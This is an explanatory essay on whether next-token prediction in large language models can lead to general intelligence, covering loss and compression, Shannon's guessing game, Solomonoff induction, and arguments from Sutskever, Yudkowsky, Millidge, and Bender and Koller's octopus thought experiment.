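# Next-token prediction and general intelligence, and the comparison with human cognition

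## What next-token prediction is and what is claimed about it

A large language model is a neural network (a very large adjustable formula) that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers make one mainly by feeding the network an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjusting it after each prediction to raise the probability of the actual continuation. Most of the finished system's knowledge comes from this training.

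Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction can lead to general intelligence. Some think it is too shallow, or too dependent on what people have already written. Others think that predicting text well enough requires understanding it, and that human brains learn in much the same way. Both sides argue over the phrase "it just predicts the next token", which is less clear than it sounds.

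### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into three: un, believ, able. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, the vocabulary, before training starts. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

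Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

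Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how good such forecasts are. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and predicting a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit. Suppose the true text continues "all the fish". The first two probabilities below are Jurafsky and Martin's, and the one for "fish" is invented to complete the example.

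| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| So long and thanks for all the | fish | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The average loss is 0.85 bits per token. If the text had continued with "that" instead of "all", the loss at the first position would have been 3.64 bits. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the model's largest losses come from confident wrong predictions.

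The three losses add up to 2.56 bits, which is also minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, the probability of the whole continuation. So a model that predicts each next token well also predicts whole texts well. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this equivalence to prove that if some test can tell the model's passages of several tokens from real ones, the next-token loss can still be reduced. This answers the objection that a system writing one token at a time cannot, in principle, produce text that stays coherent over a longer stretch. Whether training finds a network that good is a separate question.

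### Training on true text, writing from one's own

During training, the model always sees the true earlier tokens. If it gives "your" the highest probability where the text has "all", the loss reflects the error, but the next prediction is still based on "So long and thanks for all". Jurafsky and Martin use the usual term for this, teacher forcing.

Once training is over, there is no true text to supply. The model returns probabilities for the next token, a separate procedure picks one, that token is added to the input, and the cycle repeats. This process, called autoregressive generation, exposes the model to its own mistakes, which teacher forcing never did. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists error accumulation, in which a small early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it, among the main weaknesses of next-token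 prediction.

Always picking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive prose, so most systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes the bland "assistant voice" partly to low temperatures and long, cautious standing instructions. A chatbot's blandness is therefore poor evidence of the range of text the underlying model could produce.

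### The stages of training in 2026

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a current system into four stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. For openly documented models, this text comes mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's snapshots of the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which can respond oddly to requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible guess about how the document continues, since requests of this kind often come in lists.

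Instruction tuning, the most common kind of fine-tuning, fixes the problem. It trains the model with the same loss on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, but computes that loss only on the responses.

After that, the training method changes. In preference alignment, the model typically writes two answers to a request, people or another model choose the better one, and an algorithm makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics, and training makes correct outputs more likely.

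Pretraining trains the model to predict human text, and so, for the most part, does instruction tuning, which uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In the reinforcement learning stages, the model has no given sentence to match. It produces its own text, and training changes the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) according to a judgment of that text's quality or correctness. People still supply the standard for that judgment by choosing the problems and often ranking the answers. Lin adds that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is wrong to picture them as a filter around an unchanged predictor.

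### Three meanings of one phrase

"It just predicts the next token" can describe the goal of training, the mechanism the network has learned, or the form of its output.

The phrase "next-token prediction" describes the training goal of a base model, but only partly describes that of a finished product. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that a product's function can change when its makers redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers reworked it for children, with colours and moulds, and it became a toy. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its makers ever re-engineered it for that purpose, so it remains a water displacer. On this view, language models resemble Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

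The argument settles less than it seems to, because what a system is for is a separate question from what it can do. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an economics exam for American high-school students, while the version after human-feedback training scored 77 percent. Whatever made those answers possible was therefore in place before that training changed the model's function.

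The learned mechanism is harder to identify, because the training goal doesn't specify which internal calculation the network should use to lower the loss. In 2017 Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The New Atlantis recounts that he found the network had also become first-rate at detecting whether a review was favourable, although he hadn't aimed for this. Angry reviews continue differently from happy ones, so tracking the mood helped the network predict the next character.

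There is also evidence that a language model's internal calculation includes information about tokens beyond the next one. Wyatt and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-J-6B, an openly available model, that used probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact out of a network's internal activity. From the middle layers, the probes could recover tokens two or three places ahead. Wyatt and colleagues take this as proof of planning, which seems too strong. A probe shows that information is present, and the later words of a phrase as familiar as "thanks for all the fish" are easy to guess without planning. But the result is evidence against the view that the model computes nothing beyond the next word.

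The phrase is true as a description of the output, and it stays true after reinforcement learning. It also covers a model that operates a search engine, since the commands the model issues are tokens too. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a proponent of the "just prediction" view, calls it an "engineering fact". Shanahan finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to the model, so one can accept the description without having a low opinion of the system.

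Models trained on the same data can also generate text in different ways. Diffusion models for text, which Wyatt and colleagues survey, learn from the same human writing as next-token predictors, but they start with noise and refine all positions of a passage together over several rounds. Concerns about the limits of human data therefore apply fully to them, but those about writing one token at a time do not.

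### The claims in dispute

The best-known objection is that the task is too shallow for understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues popularized this view in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that models work over "fossilized" outputs of language and have no model of the world behind them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued the opposite in 2023, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". They disagree about the mechanism that models learn, and citing the training goal can't settle that because both sides agree on the goal.

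Another claim is that human-written data caps ability. According to The New Atlantis, sceptics such as Marcus expect more training to bring ever better approximations of existing human knowledge but no leap beyond it. People often confuse this claim with the worry that data will run out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites estimates that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers could run out of text without having reached a cap, and the cap, if there is one, would remain even with unlimited text. The argument for a cap is strongest for the training stages that imitate human text, and extending it to the reinforcement learning that follows requires extra premises.

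Another claim is that next-token prediction cannot produce anything new. This claim appears in official policy. Lin quotes rules for authors from the academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which describe language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative thinking as something a system either has or lacks, when one could ask which creative tasks it performs and how reliably.

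The remaining claim is that people learn the same way. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the brain learns largely by predicting its next input. If he is right, the fact that a system learned by prediction cannot rule out that it understands, because the same reasoning would rule out understanding in people.

### What would count as general intelligence

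In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that they saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in GPT-4. Hardly anyone contested what the model had done, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that people disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

The Microsoft team, led by Sébastien Bubeck, cited the breadth of GPT-4's abilities, saying it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. François Chollet, a computer scientist, had already objected to this sort of evidence in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his view as being that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. The objection applies especially to a system trained on much of the web. A high score on a law exam supports Bubeck's case, but on Chollet's view it shows little until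 we know how many similar exams were in the training data.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They used the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, took a list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, and scored AI systems from 0 to 100 percent. The AI of October 2025 lacked many of the core abilities on their list. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades depth of performance separately from breadth, but papers disagree about where it places frontier language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says it places them at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says it doesn't place them at any level of genuine AGI.

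Some people define AGI in a way that current models arguably already satisfy. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist, since Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a criterion altogether, because people differ enormously from one another and human competence is itself fitted to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. That is a fair objection to "human-level" as a mathematical definition, but a rougher one will probably do for the dispute about language models: the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains that people handle, including new ones. The phrase "including new ones" is meant to address Chollet's objection, and it is also the hardest part of the definition to test.

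### What would count as new

"New" also needs a careful definition. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three ways of producing such ideas.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as when a poet writes a fresh limerick or a chess player finds a new line of play. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, likens it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists had thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms until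 August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry that had been unthinkable.

In 2009 Boden judged that combination, the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers. Any program could pair ideas at random, but picking out the apt pairs took everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Pretraining on human text has since supplied much of that knowledge, so her ranking looks strange today. The blanket claim that nothing new can come out is therefore weakest for combination and most plausible for changes to the rules. Boden conceded, though, that the border between exploring a set of rules and changing it is a matter of judgment, because any change to a rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before.

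## Shannon's guessing game: does good prediction require understanding?

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess a text one letter at a time. Researchers still score language models in the unit he used, the bit, and a lower score means better prediction. The argument about whether a good predictor must understand what it predicts depends on what it has to know to lower that score.

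### Guessing English letter by letter

Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient possible code would need. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely and followed no pattern, each would need log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. Patterns lower the figure. Counting how often each letter occurs gives 4.03 bits, counting pairs gives 3.32, and counting triples gives about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer strings, so counting missed most of what grammar and meaning contribute. But anyone who speaks a language knows a lot about its statistics, so he used a person's guesses to estimate the entropy.

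In the simplest version, the player guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer, and moves on. On a short description of a lamplit room, the player got 89 of 129 letters right. Most of the wrong guesses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could still continue in several ways.

Shannon then wrote out the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every miss. This version keeps all the information in the original. An "identical twin" of the player, who would make exactly the same guesses, could recover the whole passage by replacing each dash with their own guess and copying the letters as written.

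In a second version, the player kept guessing each letter until they got it right. They got 79 of 102 letters and spaces on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only 8. Shannon ran the main experiment on a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player consult frequency tables and a dictionary. When the player knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

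Converting guesses into bits takes another step, because a guess shows which letter the player thought most likely but not how likely. Suppose a player finds 80 percent of letters on the first guess and the other 20 percent on the second. If every letter was an 80–20 choice between two letters, the average is 0.72 bits per letter. But the player would get the same score if 60 percent of the letters were certain, at zero bits each, and the other 40 percent were choices between two equally likely letters, at one bit each. The player would guess half of those choices correctly on the first try, and the average would be only 0.4 bits per letter.

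Shannon proved upper and lower bounds on entropy based on an ideal guesser's results. If qᵢ is the share of letters guessed correctly on the i-th try, the upper bound is the sum of −qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and the lower bound is the sum of i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. With 100 letters of context, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

Shannon warned that his small samples left considerable error and that human guessers aren't ideal. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) pointed out that his bounds on entropy generally don't converge to the true value, however long the game goes on. They had players bet on the next letter instead, at odds of 27 for 1. A player who puts a share p of her money on the right letter multiplies her money by 27p, so her winnings reveal probabilities that can't be read from guesses alone.

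A high score in this game doesn't measure how much of the passage the player understood. A player can guess the U after a Q or finish a stock phrase without following the story, but guessing the first letter of an unexpected word sometimes requires understanding it. The score combines all these guesses into one number, and most of the letters are easy ones.

### People against models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) repeated Shannon's first game with tokens instead of letters. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses on ordinary web text and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same material. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat every player.

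Practice barely helped. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent. But tokens are an unnatural unit for people, and the gap between people and language models shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

Language models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not only to name the most likely one. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment showed people two candidate tokens, one of them from the real text, and asked how likely each was. Shlegeris and colleagues used the answers to estimate the players' loss, and people again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable than the first because players could choose only among eleven probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily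 penalizes poor calibration.

This result counts against the claim that better prediction means better understanding. People wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but predicted text worse than models of its size. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details no reader would care about. Knowing how often rare names appear on the web helps a lot with that. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that models may predict better because they have more general knowledge, and notes that a system can outperform people at this game and still plan poorly.

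So beating people at the game doesn't show that a model understands more than they do. Among language models, though, better predictors may still usually understand more.

### Why prediction is compression

Shannon's twins show the link between prediction and compression. If the sender and receiver share a predictor, the sender has to transmit only what the predictor fails to predict. Arithmetic coding does this with probabilities, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the predictor assigns probability p.

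The method turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, demonstrate it on the string AIXI, with an alphabet of just A, I and X:

1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The coder divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths. The first letter is A, so it keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45.
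2. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6. The coder divides the remaining stretch in proportion to the new probabilities and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. Its width is 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27.
3. Two more letters narrow the stretch to between 0.322 and 0.341.
4. The sender transmits enough binary digits to pick out a piece of the line inside that stretch. The first digit chooses the left or right half of the line, the next chooses half of that half, and so on. Here seven digits are enough, 0101010, where ordinary storage would use 32.

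The width of the final stretch is the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability the model gave to the whole text. Each binary digit halves the remaining line, so reaching a stretch of width p takes about log₂(1/p), or −log₂ p, digits. A token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits. Rounding adds less than two bits to the entire text, however long it is. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the text.

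The bits needed to encode each token add up, over a text, to the cross-entropy loss. Training a model to predict is therefore the same as training it to compress. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the receiver needs a copy of the model to decode anything, so strictly the model's size should count toward the compressed size too.

### Pictures and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, while the standard program gzip compressed it to 32.3 percent. Chinchilla's result is about 0.66 bits per character, close to the bottom of Shannon's range. This comparison favors Chinchilla, however, because its training data included Wikipedia and the file contains formatting code as well as prose.

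Chinchilla's more surprising results were on images and speech, which were almost absent from its training data. Delétang and colleagues cut photographs into small grey patches, turned the brightness of each pixel into a text character, and gave the model the resulting text to predict. They did the same with recordings of speech. Their detailed results report that images were compressed to 48.0 percent of their original size and speech to 21.0 percent, while the paper's abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 percent. On either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text beat PNG (58.5 percent) and FLAC (30.3 percent), formats designed for images and audio.

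Chinchilla did this by picking up the regularities of each patch as it read. Its compression improved as the sequence went on, although its weights didn't change. A small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17 percent of its original size but made the images more than twice as large. So large-scale training on text had produced a fairly general skill at finding patterns in sequences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only stores and recombines phrases. But a model can predict that the next pixel will be about as bright as the last without recognizing that the picture shows a dog.

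Counting the model's size reverses the result. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data being compressed. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such a model would save space overall only on terabytes of data. Size matters to the argument about understanding because a short program that reproduces a lot of data must use some structure in it, whereas a program larger than the data could simply contain a copy.

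"Language Modeling Is Compression" also uses compressors to predict text. Any compressor can do this, since the likelier continuation is the one that adds fewer bits. Given a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords, gzip produced random-looking letters, while Chinchilla produced fluent sentences about which titles a peer may use. In the real text, the peer stays in the House without an election, but this is missing from all the samples the paper shows from the largest model. The model's sentences were well formed but had the wrong content, which is compatible with a good average loss.

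Later researchers used compression to evaluate language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) uses it to test how models handle new material. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports that models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, and that the relationship is roughly linear. In its survey of this work, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) mentions that developers also use compression to select training data. The correlation supports the link between prediction and ability, but only among language models. People guess tokens poorly, so placing them on the same line would rank them below GPT-2.

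### The ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described what a perfect predictor would do. It would consider every prediction program that anyone could possibly write, and combine all of their forecasts, giving shorter programs more weight. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(q), so each extra bit of length halves it. The probability of a sequence x is then

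S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to x, and the sum runs over all the programs.

Since every program is in the sum, S(x) can never be smaller than any one program's contribution. Taking logarithms gives the guarantee that Delétang and colleagues derive:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

To encode a sequence, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most as many bits as the best program does, plus the length of that program. If a 10,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor will use at most 10,000 bits on that sequence, however long it is. This is the best formal support for the idea that prediction leads to understanding, because a predictor that does as well as the true process behind the data has, in effect, found that process or an equivalent one.

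No computer can run it, though, because working out the sum exactly requires knowing whether each program will eventually produce its forecast or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. Running more programs for longer gives a better approximation, but there is no way to tell how much the programs still running would change it.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. A program that simulates a physicist might be billions of bits long, and the guarantee allows the predictor to lose that many bits relative to the program before it predicts as well. The theorem doesn't address what a real network learns from limited text and computing.

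### The detective, the prime numbers and the professor

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the argument the day after GPT-4 came out, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He asks us to imagine a long detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict that name well, you have to have followed the clues. He argues more generally that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that compresses text well enough has to represent whatever produced it.

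Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* goes further, arguing that predicting a text can take much more intelligence than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply, but to predict the primes from the product, a reader would have to factor it, which may be beyond anyone. The results section of a scientific paper is a more realistic example. The scientists only had to run the experiment and report what happened, but a predictor has to work out the result in advance.

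In *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a less extreme example. A student asks an experienced physics professor a new question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript contains none of the thinking. They argue that a model that can predict the answer the first time it appears must be able to do that kind of physics at least as well as the professor.

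This argument seems right about a model that succeeds. A model that reliably predicted new answers in physics would be doing physics by any useful definition. Yudkowsky's examples also refute the common assumption that predicting human text gets no harder once a model is as clever as the people who wrote it.

But these examples don't show that training comes close to succeeding. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which makes the game extraordinarily difficult in theory. A program trained on it would still win only a third of the time. Similarly, a network that can't factor the products of primes will learn only that a number of a certain length comes next.

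In another reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter calls this a matter of "cognitive economy". Brains also predict their input, and predicting it perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe, so the task's unlimited difficulty doesn't distinguish models from people. The commenter focuses instead on where a system with limited resources can reduce its errors most efficiently.

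### What the culprit's name is worth

Suppose the detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and a model needs 3 bits per token on average, or 300,000 bits for the whole book. That rate is a reasonable assumption, since GPT-J needed about 3.6 bits per token on mixed text in the tests by Shlegeris and colleagues. Suppose also that there are eight suspects. A model that has understood nothing about the crime but can list the suspects gives each a probability of one eighth, so it needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, while a model that has solved the case with complete certainty needs none.

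Solving the murder therefore saves at most 3 bits out of 300,000, or 0.001 percent, which lowers the average loss from 3 bits per token to 2.99997. A model could reduce its loss just as much by predicting commas very slightly better. By comparison, going from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-J, which has 6 billion, lowered the loss by roughly half a bit per token, about 17,000 times as much.

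The estimate is a little unfair to Sutskever. A reader who suspects the right person will also be less surprised by earlier scenes, and a model that was confidently wrong would lose more than 3 bits. A fairer calculation would also count every other text in which inference improves prediction. If inference saved 3 bits on one token in a thousand, the average saving would be 0.003 bits per token, which is a hundred times the saving in the detective example but still only 0.1% of the loss.

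Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, further gains in prediction become harder to achieve, so a tiny improvement in the average loss might reflect a large improvement in reasoning. The average loss alone can't show whether it does. Nor can a correct guess at the culprit in a detective novel, since the model may have been trained on a plot summary or learned that the least suspicious character usually did it. Finding out would require a new novel whose solution follows from the clues and breaks the conventions of the genre.

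Sutskever himself said in the 2023 conversation that the models' unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their usefulness. By late 2025 he was calling their ability to generalize "inadequate", according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

### Predicting what people would write

The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a different objection in 2025. Even if training produced a perfect predictor of the web, the model would still predict what people would write, including their mistakes. The most accurate continuation of "The solution to this famous unsolved problem is" would be that nobody knows, or a crank's theory, so giving the correct answer would be a bad prediction even if the model had worked it out.

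A cleverer prompt, such as one that presents the text as a textbook from 2050, doesn't obviously help. A page on today's web that claims to come from 2050 is probably fiction, and a good predictor would account for that. Millidge argues that better prediction at first brings more truthful output, because true statements about everyday matters are common, but that the two diverge as the model gets better at predicting the particular ways in which people are wrong.

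Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in 2023, arguing that predicting someone's mistakes is different from being prone to them, just as an actress who plays a bad chess player may be good at chess. To foresee that a pupil will write 54 for 7 × 8, it helps to know both the right answer and the usual slips. This is a fair point, but it may also be easier for a model to copy the process that leads to the mistake, and no predictor can foresee truly random mistakes. Researchers have to check case by case whether a network that predicts a wrong answer also represents the right one internally.

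The other reply is that developers can train the predictor further before anyone uses it. If pretraining supplies the knowledge, as Sutskever holds, later training may get the model to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are on the opposite side of the debate about AI's prospects, make a similar observation: current models often avoid the most likely continuation, as when ChatGPT changes the punchline of a dirty joke. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, at least where someone can judge the answers, but he objects to the claim that prediction alone would be enough.

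He also doubts that the web contains enough information to determine how the minds behind it work. Many different accounts of human psychology are consistent with the same pages. A scientist would run an experiment to separate them, but a model in pretraining can't intervene. Where its training text fits several explanations equally well, even a perfect reasoner would remain unsure which is right.

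## The octopus and the Othello board: can a model learn about the world from sequences alone?

Bender and Koller (2020) raised an earlier and broader version of Millidge's doubt about whether text determines the minds behind it. Some researchers were then crediting models such as GPT-2 with natural language understanding (NLU). In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means. Philosophers and psychologists have since questioned Bender and Koller's account of meaning. Other researchers have looked inside small models for a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that the system uses to predict or act.

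### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict how B will answer A, and then he cuts the cable and takes B's place.

O manages small talk because his replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O has never seen a rope or a coconut. But he has noticed that B tends to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A accepts it. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and O can't give a useful answer.

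The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers use it to get across, which concerns something outside language, such as a window that the listener should open.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, the marks on the page.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to reconstruct the relation.

If all three hold, a system trained only on form can't learn meaning from any amount of text. The argument doesn't cover systems that also learn from photographs or from listeners' reactions, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could supply part of what is missing.

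The argument depends mostly on the third premise. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They call this test ridiculous and say it is meant to be unfair, since nothing in the training data shows what the code does. They concede that real code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input, but they think a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. This seems wrong for next-token prediction. A model that has to predict the expected value in a unit test lowers its loss by working out what the code returns, and it can do this without being told what a unit test is.

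Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, offers a version of the octopus thought experiment with a human learner. She asks whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and food, if someone had removed every book with pictures or non-Thai text. She argues that you could do it only by bringing in outside information, such as by finding a Thai translation of a book you know well.

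You could still learn the Thai numerals from the page numbers, and which word means "plus" from the tables in a school arithmetic book. Bender could reply that you already knew arithmetic. But a learner who knew no arithmetic could find the rules behind the tables and complete new ones correctly. Whether that learner would know what the word for seven means depends on the first premise, which defines meaning as a link to something outside language.

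The octopus story also combines a claim about reference with a claim about behaviour. The first is that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which is hard to dispute. The second is Bender and Koller's prediction that O's use of language will eventually go wrong. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction, although they were trained on far more text about bears than O could have overheard.

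Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference. People always have new things to say, so O would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But besides memorizing replies or grasping meanings, a learner might discover the rules that generate the sequences, and researchers can test whether a network does this.

### What the parrot adds

The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues was mostly about the harms of large models, such as those caused by biased training data. It defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely the forms are to combine, without reference to meaning.

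The octopus argument is about what the training data leave out. It could be right even if the parrot definition is wrong about the mechanism that training produces, because a network could build an orderly internal model of something without having any link to the thing itself.

A model that produces new sentences can still fit the definition. In an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender points out that "stochastic" means randomized according to a probability distribution, so she never claimed that models repeat their training text word for word. She does claim that a model's output is true or useful only by chance. Taken literally, this is a strong empirical claim that a low enough error rate would refute.

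A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, argues that the critique holds only on some interpretations, and that confusion about it persists because nobody defined it clearly. On one interpretation that holds, fluency by itself is weak evidence of understanding because people can't help making sense of fluent text, as A did with the octopus's compliment. Fluency would be weak evidence in people too, given the findings that the brain handles language and reasoning largely in separate regions.

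### Meaning as a web of relations

The strongest philosophical reply rejects the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that some terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have a meaning but no object to point at. The argument extends to concrete words. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record. You would recognise each of these as a stamp even if you had never considered it before, so your knowledge of stamps can't be a list of objects. You know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

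Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Force equals mass times acceleration" makes sense to people who couldn't say what mass ultimately is. Likewise, the symbol AND means "and" because of how it combines with TRUE and FALSE. Text contains evidence of such relations.

Piantadosi and Hill explain how a learner could recover people's concepts from text. Those concepts generated the text, much as gravity generated the moon's movements, so a learner could work backward from the text as physicists worked out gravity from those movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. The analogy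 shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a limited record can reveal, though it doesn't prove that text contains enough information about thought.

Direct evidence also comes from a study cited by Piantadosi and Hill, in which models trained on text had recovered the main geometry of colour space, where orange lies between red and yellow. In another study, a few examples linking words to real things were enough for language models to align the rest of their structure with the world. If that result holds generally, the octopus is missing less than it seemed, because being shown a handful of objects might enable him to identify many others.

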